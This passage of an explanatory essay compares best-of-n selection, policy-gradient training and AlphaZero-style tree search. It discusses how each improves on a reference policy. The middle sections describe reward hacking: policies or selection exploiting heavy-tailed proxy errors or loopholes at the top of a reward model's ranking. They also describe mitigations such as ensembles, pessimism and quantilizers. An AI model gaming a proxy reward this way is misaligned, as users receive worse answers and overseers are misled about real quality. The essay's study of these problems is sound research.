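None of this works if only the full set of six earns a reward. All sixteen samples then almost always get the same reward, so the model learns nothing useful from the one selected. Repetition can exceed the log n limit only where partial success earns more reward than none, which is also when policy gradients can reach rare behaviour.

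Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners is closely related to policy-gradient training. The first step of fine-tuning on a winner raises its log-probability, as a policy-gradient update would if the winner had a weight of one and the losing responses had a weight of zero. Repeated best-of-n with fine-tuning is therefore a kind of policy-gradient training with an unusual sample weighting. Like repeated best-of-n, PPO moves far from its starting point because each round builds on the last. AlphaZero's training loop repeats a similar cycle, using tree search for selection.

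Gui and colleagues got marginal gains from training on winners alone, so the calculation above shows what repetition makes possible but is a poor guide to how much a developer should expect from each round.

### Four meanings of "harder"

Whether training or selection takes less computation depends on how many prompts the model will answer. Chen and colleagues' training run generated about 1.2 million responses and helped roughly as much as drawing one extra response per question and selecting with a perfect checker. Ignoring the computation needed to update the weights and check answers, training would therefore take less computation than selection after about 1.2 million questions. A widely used model answers many more than that, but someone with a few difficult problems and a good checker would do better to use the computation for selection.

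For rare responses, the answer depends on whether partial success earns some reward. If it does, training has the advantage. Otherwise, selection only has to draw the response once, while training may fail to make it common and can make other rare responses even rarer.

| What "harder" could mean | Which method leads | Why, and under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| More reward per nat | Best-of-n | It comes close to the theoretical ceiling, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence |
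| Greater total distance from the reference policy | PPO, or repeated best-of-n with fine-tuning | Each round builds on the last, while a single round of best-of-n needs exponentially more draws |
| More reward per unit of computation | Best-of-n for a few prompts, training for very many | Selection costs extra for every prompt, while training costs a large amount once |
| More rare responses found | Best-of-n for isolated responses, training where partial success earns reward | Selection needs a reliable checker and enough draws; training needs successes to build on |

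## What happens to real quality as selection against a reward model gets stronger?

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, real quality rose at first and then fell as selection against a proxy grew stronger. Stronger selection always raises the average proxy score, but its effect on real quality depends on how large the proxy's errors can get and which responses they favour.

### The winner among noisy scores

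Suppose someone chooses among three options whose true values are all zero. The estimate of each value is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects a gain that isn't there. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased, because that option is more likely than the others to have had a positive error.

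The curse weakens as the true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulation results.

The usual statistical remedy is to shrink the estimates. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the group average, and noisier estimates further. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the average true value is zero, the best guess at an option's true value is half its score.

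In best-of-n selection, halving every score gives a more accurate estimate of quality, but the same response still wins. Shrinking scores toward the average changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A score of 4 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 then shrinks to 0.4, while a score of 3 with an error standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5. So a selection rule can do better than best-of-n if it uses some information about which scores are more reliable.

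### Light tails and heavy tails

Whether errors in the proxy score reduce the gain from selection or remove it depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the true quality of the reference policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error.

If the errors follow the same normal distribution as real quality, half of any gain in proxy score is real. Best-of-n then achieves 71% of the improvement it would achieve with an error-free score, whatever n is, and extra draws always help.

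Now suppose that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The table compares the two cases.

| Draws (n) | Normal errors: proxy score | Normal errors: true quality | Power-law errors: proxy score | Power-law errors: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 18 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 56 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.72 | 177 | 0.03 |

With power-law errors, going from 100 to 10,000 draws makes the proxy score ten times higher but removes most of the small gain in real quality. A score of 100 could come from an average response (quality 0) with an error of 100, or from a response of quality 3 with an error of 97. Errors near 97 are only about 10% more common than errors near 100, while responses of quality 3 are about 90 times rarer than average ones. Nearly all of a very high score is therefore error.

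Power-law errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, that probability falls at least exponentially fast.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the same distinction matters when a KL penalty limits optimisation. The optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true quality as the penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed, but if errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true quality than the base model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it. A related forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, gives the light-tailed result for errors that are independent of true quality.

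The power-law example shows how a policy can greatly raise its proxy score while incurring little KL penalty. About one response in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that gave such responses 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the reference policy, would raise the average proxy score by about 2,000. It would be only 0.02 nats from the reference policy, and 99.9% of its answers would be no better than before. This would not work with normal errors, because the KL divergence needed to reach an error of size x grows with x², while the reward grows only with x. Best-of-n could not exploit such rare responses in practice, because it would need about a trillion samples to find one.

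Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. Their measurement is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart, but it does not explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed, because independent normal errors never make quality fall in the example above. The most likely explanation is that real errors are not independent of quality, and that the highest-scoring responses include an unusual number of bad ones.

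### A loophole at the top of the ranking

Suppose a response's true quality equals its proxy quantile, except that the top 5% of responses by proxy score exploit a loophole and have zero quality. Average quality is then 0.45 for a single draw from the reference policy, 0.62 for best-of-4 and 0.39 for best-of-16. Best-of-100 returns a worthless response more than 99% of the time. The proxy's error never exceeds 1, so heavy-tailed error does not cause this decline. A perfect optimiser of this proxy would produce only worthless responses, and a developer would get the highest average quality by stopping at four draws.

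Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case with real text. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and made true reward fall as proxy reward rose among the highest-scoring responses. Even when they did this only for the top 5%, well-tuned soft best-of-n, which sometimes returns lower-scoring candidates, achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

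They also claim, as a theorem, that true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call reward hacking inevitable in the theorem's title, but there is no hacking when true reward rises throughout.

The theorem is also too broad, because it is stated for any bounded true reward. Suppose responses are worth 1 if their proxy quantile is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. Average true reward is then 0.40 with one draw, 0.61 with three, 0.14 with 20 and 0.63 with 1,000, so it changes direction twice, which the theorem rules out. For best-of-n, the claim holds if true reward changes direction at most once between the bottom and the top of the proxy ranking. That condition is plausible when there is a single loophole at the top, but a developer can't check it from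 proxy scores alone.

### The best that any method can do

A reward model can look accurate on typical responses and still be badly wrong about rare ones. Suppose true reward runs from 0 to 1 and the reward model's average squared error is 0.0001, or a root-mean-square error of 0.01. One response in 10,000 could still be worthless and get a perfect score. Best-of-10,000 would then draw at least one such response 63% of the time.

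Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much damage errors of this kind can do. They measure regret, which is how far a method's average true reward falls below that of some better policy chosen for comparison. For any selection method, they prove, there are cases where

regret ≥ ¼ √(C × ε²)

ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses. C measures how poorly the reference policy covers the better policy's responses. It is the average, over those responses, of the better policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. If the better policy samples only from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, C is 100. With the typical error of 0.01 from the example, regret is then at least 0.025 in the worst case, however much computation the method uses. The result holds for values of C from 16 upwards.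 It guarantees only that some bad combination of true reward and reward model exists, so a developer with a particular reward model may do much better.

Best-of-n may miss the good responses if it draws too few samples, but drawing too many leads it to select the reward model's rare mistakes, because it can make any response up to n times as probable. The damage from those mistakes is at most about √(n × ε²). In the example, this limit is 0.1 for 100 draws and 1, the whole range of the reward, for 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the damage does grow at this rate.

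Choosing n well limits the harm, but in the worst case best-of-n still falls short of the theoretical limit. Its regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's typical error, while the lower bound for all methods shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε became 1,000 times smaller, the lower bound would fall by a factor of 1,000, but the guarantee for best-of-n would improve only by a factor of about 100.

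Huang and colleagues therefore propose a method called inference-time pessimism. It multiplies each response's reference probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ. β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In practice, the method draws a batch of responses to estimate λ, then goes through them one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts.

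The multiplier grows linearly with the score, up to a ceiling that depends on β. Extra draws make the method follow this rule more exactly, but they don't push it further towards rare responses that the reward model may score wrongly. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, true reward stays above a fixed floor however many draws the method makes. With the right β, its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but that β depends on C and ε, and developers rarely know either.

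They tested the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and 8,192 draws. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference policy.

| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
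| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the smallest reward model, heavy selection was worse than no selection. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of draws grew, while the proxy score kept rising. Pessimism avoided the loss, but its gain of +0.9 was within the margin of error of zero. With the two largest reward models, the differences between methods were within the margins of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for each reward model but fixed n at 8,192. So a better reward model helped far more than a more careful selection rule.

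### Average quality or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They judge a method by its win rate against the reference policy, with true reward deciding each comparison, and measure the reward model's error as the share of pairs of typical responses that it ranks in the wrong order. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n has the best possible worst-case performance, up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n still overoptimises if n is too large.

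This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because average reward and win rate can rank policies very differently. Suppose best-of-n returns a response at the 99th percentile worth 0.5, while an ideal policy returns one at the 99.9th percentile worth 1. The ideal policy earns twice the reward, but its win rate is only 0.9 percentage points higher. Huang and colleagues construct bad cases for best-of-n that depend on rare responses with very high true reward, and missing those responses barely changes the win rate.

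When every answer is either right or wrong, average reward and win rate rise and fall together, and both theories imply that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why pessimism often had no significant advantage in their experiments, which all used such tasks.

Inference-time pessimism and Sriraman and Block's alternative can each do badly by the other's standard. Sriraman and Block show that regret, measured by win rate, can be any number of times larger for inference-time pessimism than for their own method. They also show that a small share of misordered pairs doesn't guarantee a small loss in average reward.

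Win rate suits chat assistants because developers usually have only comparisons between answers. But it measures danger poorly, since a slightly clumsy answer and a disastrous one each count as one loss. Average reward matters more when the concern is rare, severe loopholes, and best-of-n has a weaker guarantee for average reward than for win rate.

The guarantee for win rate also requires a very accurate reward model, because the possible damage grows with n times the share of misordered pairs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), reward models trained on simulated preferences agreed with 60–75% of held-out labels. If a quarter of pairs really are in the wrong order, the bound guarantees nothing from about four draws upwards. Best-of-n often works well with far more draws, presumably because real errors do much less harm than the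 worst case.

### What more comparisons buy

These theories take the reward model as given, but developers can improve it by collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much real quality a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is a suitable answer to any given prompt with probability p. If a developer has M comparisons and limits the policy to a KL divergence of K from the reference policy, then

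gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K part is the best-of-n ceiling discussed earlier. The other part comes from counting the responses that the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on average. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit.

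Because of the logarithm and the square root, more data improves quality slowly. Doubling the ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The formula also gives a reason to stop optimising once K reaches log(pM). Beyond that point, moving further from the reference policy can't raise the ceiling, but it still gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

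To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 or more of these pairs. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy.

These peaks closely followed a straight line when plotted against √(log M). For the smallest proxy, the line explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Across all three sizes, it explained between 97% and 99% of the variation when the gold model's labels were exact, and about 95–96% when added noise changed about a third of them.

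The experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about as well as the square-root form, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. The fits also left the slope and starting point free, so they don't test the size of the predicted ceiling. The proxies had to score answers to new prompts, so their success depended on how well a neural network generalises, which the theory reduces to a single number, p.

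### Limiting or randomising n

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer responses. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the n at which one more draw stops improving true reward. It needs true-reward scores for a sample of responses, perhaps from human raters or from a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. The developer has to collect these scores only once.

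The experiments used proxies of 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model. When true reward rose and then fell, the procedure found a good stopping point. In some runs the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, and the best policy was the reference policy with no selection.

Making n random doesn't remove the need for a limit. The Poisson version of best-of-n described earlier optimizes the proxy more efficiently, but in the experiments true reward still fell once the average number of draws grew too large. It can help limit this decline because a developer can adjust the average smoothly to get close to the peak in true reward.

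Besides n, soft best-of-n lets the developer adjust how strongly it favours high scores. Khalaf and colleagues found that tuning this strength gave about the same peak quality as choosing the best n, and let the developer keep drawing many responses.

### Using disagreement between reward models

Comparing the scores from several reward models shows which scores to trust. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A response that exploits an error in one model gets a lower combined score if the other four don't share that error.

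The researchers ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and measured quality with a larger gold reward model. They combined the scores of several reward models by averaging them, taking the lowest, or penalising disagreement. With correct training labels, all three methods avoided overoptimisation, and their final gold scores were up to 30% higher than the average for single reward models. When the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong, the advantage rose to as much as 75%. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement still avoided overoptimisation, but averaging did not, because one very high score can raise a bad response's average enough for it to be selected.

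With PPO, the two cautious ways of combining reward models reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when a small KL penalty was added. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger to prevent it, which noticeably lowered quality.

Ensembles help only with errors that their members don't share. If each of five models has an independent 1% chance of overrating a certain bad response, the chance that all five do so is one in ten billion. But if all five learned from raters who prefer long answers, they will all overrate long answers, and there will be no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

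### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer picks a response at random from the top fraction of the reference policy's responses, as ranked by the proxy. Sriraman and Block arrive at this rule while looking for a version of best-of-n that doesn't get worse with more draws. To sample from the top 1/M of responses, their method draws N candidates and returns one at random from the best N/M.

A quantilizer limits expected harm however wrong the proxy is. If it samples from the top 1/M, no response is more than M times as probable as under the reference policy, so its expected harm is at most M times the reference policy's. For example, if one response in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer for the top 1% returns a disaster at most once in 10,000 answers, even if disasters get the highest scores. In that case, best-of-1,000,000 would return one 63% of the time.

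Best-of-n has a similar cap of n, which rises with every extra draw. A quantilizer can use extra draws to locate the top fraction more accurately without raising its cap. It produces the same distribution of responses as the threshold method that Beirami and colleagues studied, so at an equal cap it has a higher win rate on proxy score than best-of-n but moves further from the reference policy.

In the earlier example with a worthless top 5%, a quantilizer for the top quarter returns responses with an average true quality of 0.68, which is higher than best-of-n reaches at any n. A quantilizer for the top 5% would return only worthless responses. The cap therefore works best when the loophole is rare under the reference policy, and choosing the fraction requires knowing roughly how rare it is.

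In these cases, a quantilizer preserves quality by deliberately giving up most of the proxy reward that a stronger optimiser could reach. The limits of ordinary policy-gradient training can preserve quality by accident, because a policy that never samples a rare loophole never learns to exploit it. A developer who replaces such training with stronger selection loses that protection and needs a proxy with rarer faults. With best-of-n, doubling n can almost double how often a rare, high-scoring fault reaches the user, so the fault has to become about half as common to keep the risk the same.

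## How does AlphaZero-style tree search improve on the policy it starts from?

Unlike best-of-n selection, tree search can abandon a bad line of play before finishing it. DeepMind used a version called Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, and in its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

Both programs use a neural network that outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value estimate, which predicts the game's result on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The programs also have the exact rules of the game, so they can work out which position follows any move.

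### One simulation at a time

A search consists of hundreds or thousands of simulations, each starting from the current position, which is the root of the tree. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, every simulation goes through the same steps:

1. Selection: the program follows moves down the tree, choosing the move with the highest PUCT score (defined below) at each position, until it reaches a position that it has not yet explored.
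2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree, with a record for each legal move that starts at zero visits and an average value of zero.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates the position's value and supplies a probability for each move, called the move's prior. If the game has ended, the program uses the actual result.
4. Backup: the program passes the value back along the path to the root. Every move on the path gains a visit, and the new value enters its average, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

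The PUCT score of a move a in a position s is

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the N(s, a) simulations that have gone through the move, and P(s, a) is the move's prior. The sum runs over all legal moves b, so it counts every simulation that has chosen a move from this position. The constant c sets how strongly the search explores. The second part of the score is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. A move's bonus grows slowly while the search visits other moves instead.

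After the last simulation, the program picks a move at the root by visit count. In a match, it plays the most-visited move.

Choosing the move with the most visits gives some protection against the optimizer's curse. In best-of-n, one overestimated score is enough to win, but a move needs a good average over many simulations to collect most of the visits. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) argues that traditional chess engines carry the largest evaluation errors up to the root because they assume best play by both sides, while averaging over many positions lets errors cancel. Averaging only cancels errors that vary from position to position, so it doesn't help if the network overrates every position that follows a certain move.

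### A strong move with a prior of 1%

Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the network gives A a prior of 0.99 and B a prior of 0.01. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.5, and every simulation through B returns 0.9. If draws are impossible, these values correspond to winning chances of 75% and 95%, so B is better. The exploration constant is 1.5, and an unvisited move has a value of 0.

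After N simulations that have all gone through A, the scores are

A: 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.99 × √N / (1 + N)

B: 0 + 1.5 × 0.01 × √N

| Simulations so far (N) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.647 | 0.150 |
| 800 | 0.552 | 0.424 |
| 1,302 | 0.5411 | 0.5412 |

The search first tries B, the better move, after about 1,300 simulations. That visit returns 0.9, and every simulation then goes through B until the total reaches about 123,000. B overtakes A in visits only after about 2,600 simulations.

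AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during training, and AlphaZero ran 800. With 1,600 simulations, move B gets 298 visits (19%), and a program that plays the most visited move still plays A. With 800, the search never visits B.

The delay grows with the inverse square of the prior. If B's prior were 0.001, the search would first try it after about 113,000 simulations. If moves were instead drawn at random from the prior, B would have an even chance of appearing within 69 draws in the original example and 693 in this one. PUCT is therefore slower than plain sampling at finding a single improbable move.

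Tree search has the advantage when several moves in a row must be right. In the earlier example of six choices in a row, each with a 10% chance of being right, an even chance of success takes about 693,000 complete draws. If the value estimate rises with each right choice, tree search can find the choices one after another. With a prior of 0.1, the search tries B after 26 simulations, so each choice would take perhaps a few dozen.

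The delay also depends on the starting value of unvisited moves, which is zero. If A were worth −0.5 instead of 0.5, the search would try B after six simulations, because B's starting value would be higher than A's value. The search therefore explores more widely in bad positions than in good ones.

### Noise at the root

DeepMind's programs add random noise to the priors at the root while they generate training games. For AlphaGo Zero, the noisy prior is

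P = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × η

where p is the network's probability for the move and η is the move's share of the noise. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that add up to one. With the setting DeepMind used for Go, a few moves usually get most of the noise and the rest get almost none. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues set this parameter in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves, with 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go.

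If B gets 20% of the noise, its prior rises from 0.01 to 0.0575. The search then tries B after about 60 simulations, and by 800 simulations B has nearly 90% of the visits. If B were a bad move, its low value would soon outweigh the bonus, so the search would waste only a few simulations on it.

The noise applies only at the root, so a rare move several turns ahead benefits from it only if a later training game reaches the position where that move is available. AlphaGo Zero also varies its play during the first 30 moves of each training game by picking moves at random in proportion to their visit counts.

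### From search back into the network

During training, the program plays against itself, using a search to choose every move. For each position, it stores the share of visits that each root move received, π(a), and the final result of the game, z. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights to lower

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part brings the value estimate v closer to the game's result, and the second brings the network's move probabilities p(a) closer to the search's visit shares. The improved network then guides the next searches.

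Training the network to imitate the search is a form of distillation, and it resembles repeated best-of-n with fine-tuning. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) place it in a family of methods that includes expert iteration, a term from earlier work by Anthony, Tian and Barber. The search is the expert that the network imitates.

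In the two-move example with 1,600 simulations, the network's target for B is 19%. If the network matched this target exactly, the next search would try B after 10 simulations and give it about 93% of the visits. Real networks change in small steps and have to fit many positions at once, but repeating the loop can still turn a move that started at 1% into the usual choice.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, without human games. Silver and colleagues report that it generated 4.9 million games in about three days of training, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A new network took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network.

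### How the update differs from a policy gradient's

A policy gradient method updates the policy using the moves it plays and the rewards that follow. A search compares several moves from the same position before playing any of them, and supplies a target probability for every move. The network can therefore learn about a move that never appears in an actual game. Search in effect turns a reward problem into a supervised one, although the quality of the search limits the quality of the targets.

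Imitating the search also gives a larger update than the policy gradient does. In the two-move example, the average policy gradient on B's logit is B's probability times the gap between B's value and the policy's mean value, or 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.504), which is about 0.004. The gradient from imitating the 1,600-simulation search is 0.186 − 0.01, or 0.176, about 44 times as large.

With 800 simulations and no noise, the search never visits B, so B's target is zero and the push is −0.01. The network learns to play the better move even less often, whereas the average policy gradient still raises that move's probability. Imitating a search that is too short can therefore be worse than not searching.

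*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero does not guarantee a better policy when the number of simulations is small. For training on limited hardware, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute may mostly repeat the network's initial preference, producing many positions but little new information about which moves to prefer.

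According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. These estimates can be slow to become accurate because each game provides a separate policy target for every position, but only one final result shared by all of them.

Danihelka and colleagues introduced Gumbel AlphaZero in 2022 to improve short searches. As *MiniZero* (2023) describes it, the program adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each root move's logit and keeps the k moves with the highest totals, which amounts to drawing k different moves from the prior. It divides simulations among these moves, drops the worse half, and repeats until one remains. If there are only two legal moves and k = 2, it tries both immediately, but when there are hundreds, the initial draw can still miss an improbable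 move.

The program ranks each move by the sum of its random number, its logit and an increasing function of its estimated value. If the program kept every move and used exact values, it would choose each move with probability proportional to the prior times the exponential of that function. This has the same form as the policy that gets the most reward for a given KL divergence, which best-of-n only approximates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method comes with a proof that it improves on the prior, which is unusual for tree search.

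Gumbel AlphaZero also builds its training targets from estimated values rather than visit counts, because its search visits so few moves. It fills in the values of unvisited moves from the network's value estimate. Some other search variants have a network estimate each move's value directly. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) reports experiments in which the errors of these direct estimates varied more than the errors of value estimates for positions, which is a reason for caution about moves the search has not visited.

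### What the visit counts optimise

DeepMind's researchers designed the PUCT rule by hand. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) show that its visit counts nevertheless approximate the solution to a standard optimisation problem. That solution is the policy y that maximises

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(P, y)

The first part is the average value of a move drawn from y, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior P. The strength of the penalty, λ, is roughly c/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so quadrupling N roughly halves λ.

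This KL divergence is the reverse of the one developers usually apply to language models. It averages log(P(a)/y(a)) over moves drawn from the prior rather than from the new policy. It becomes infinite if y gives zero probability to any move that has nonzero probability under the prior, so the ideal policy gives every such move some probability.

The solution is

y(a) = P(a) × λ / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Grill and colleagues prove that each simulation goes to the move for which an extra visit would raise the objective fastest. If the values stay fixed, the visit shares approach this solution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

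Like best-of-n, tree search multiplies each move's reference probability by a factor that rises with the move's score, and in both methods more computation reduces the reference policy's influence. However, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the factor in tree search also depends on the gaps between them. If B's lead over A grew, tree search would shift more probability to B even though their order stayed the same.

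The formula also makes the difference between tree search and policy gradients more precise. A policy-gradient method would take one small step towards the solution of a problem like this, whereas tree search approximates the solution in each position and the network then learns to reproduce it.

The approximation can be poor when the search finds a good move late. In the two-move example, the formula gives B a probability of 91% after 1,600 simulations, but B has only 19% of the visits. After 123,000 simulations, both figures are about 99%.

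Grill and colleagues therefore propose using the formula instead of the visit counts to search, act and train. Their version outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks, particularly with few simulations. However, because the formula reacts faster, it is also more sensitive to a wrong value estimate. In the example, it gives B a probability of about 90% after a single visit. If that visit's value estimate were wrong, the visit counts would react more slowly, and later simulations would have a chance to correct it.

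### How much strength the search adds

The most direct way to measure the effect of search is to have the same network play with and without it. Silver and colleagues did this with a larger AlphaGo Zero network that had trained for about 40 days. They measured playing strength in Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, playing its most probable move | 3,055 |
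| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds per move | 5,185 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search, although nobody has tested the formula for a rating gap this large. The network alone is nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which did use search. So the policy already contains much of what earlier searches found, and the 2,130 points measure only what one more search adds to it.

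Tree search can also improve networks trained outside AlphaZero's training loop. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for 9×9 Go networks trained with KLENT, a regularised policy-optimisation method. When combined with a ready-made Gumbel tree search, the networks played better as the number of simulations per move increased, in tests of up to 800.

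*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far extra training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Over the range where strength was rising, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points.

On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the size of the search tree from 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a fifteenfold cut in search with no loss of strength, until the tree held only one position. Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training for the same gain in strength. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position. The same trade-off exists between best-of-n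 selection and training.

Jones also noticed that the results resemble best-of-n. A player with twice as much computation won about two-thirds of its games. The same happens if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins, which is best-of-2n against best-of-n. I would not make much of this resemblance, because a tenfold advantage is worth exactly 400 Elo points in the random-number game, compared with the 500 that Jones measured, and Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found a similar general pattern of scaling with computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

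### Where planning helps MuZero

These ratings come from board games, where looking ahead matters a great deal. Hamrick and colleagues studied a wider range of eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment instead of receiving the rules.

The experiment compared versions of the system with search removed from different parts. In the table, 0% is the score of a randomly initialised policy and 100% is the score of the full system.

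| Where MuZero uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| To produce training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both purposes during training, and at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, which provided better targets and better actions. The better actions led the agent into situations that were more useful to learn from. Search at test time usually added little, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum. This fits the large gain for AlphaGo Zero and suggests that the gain may not be as large in every task.

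When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, the resulting policies still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Using the PUCT rule below the root made no measurable difference except in Go. These tests measured the trained policy without search, so they show that a good policy can be learned from shallow searches, but not that two steps are enough when searching during a difficult game. Hamrick and colleagues also suggest that many popular test environments require little sophisticated reasoning.

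Increasing the number of simulations during training helped overall, but too many lowered scores in many of the tasks. Scores declined similarly at test time, perhaps partly because of errors in the learned model.

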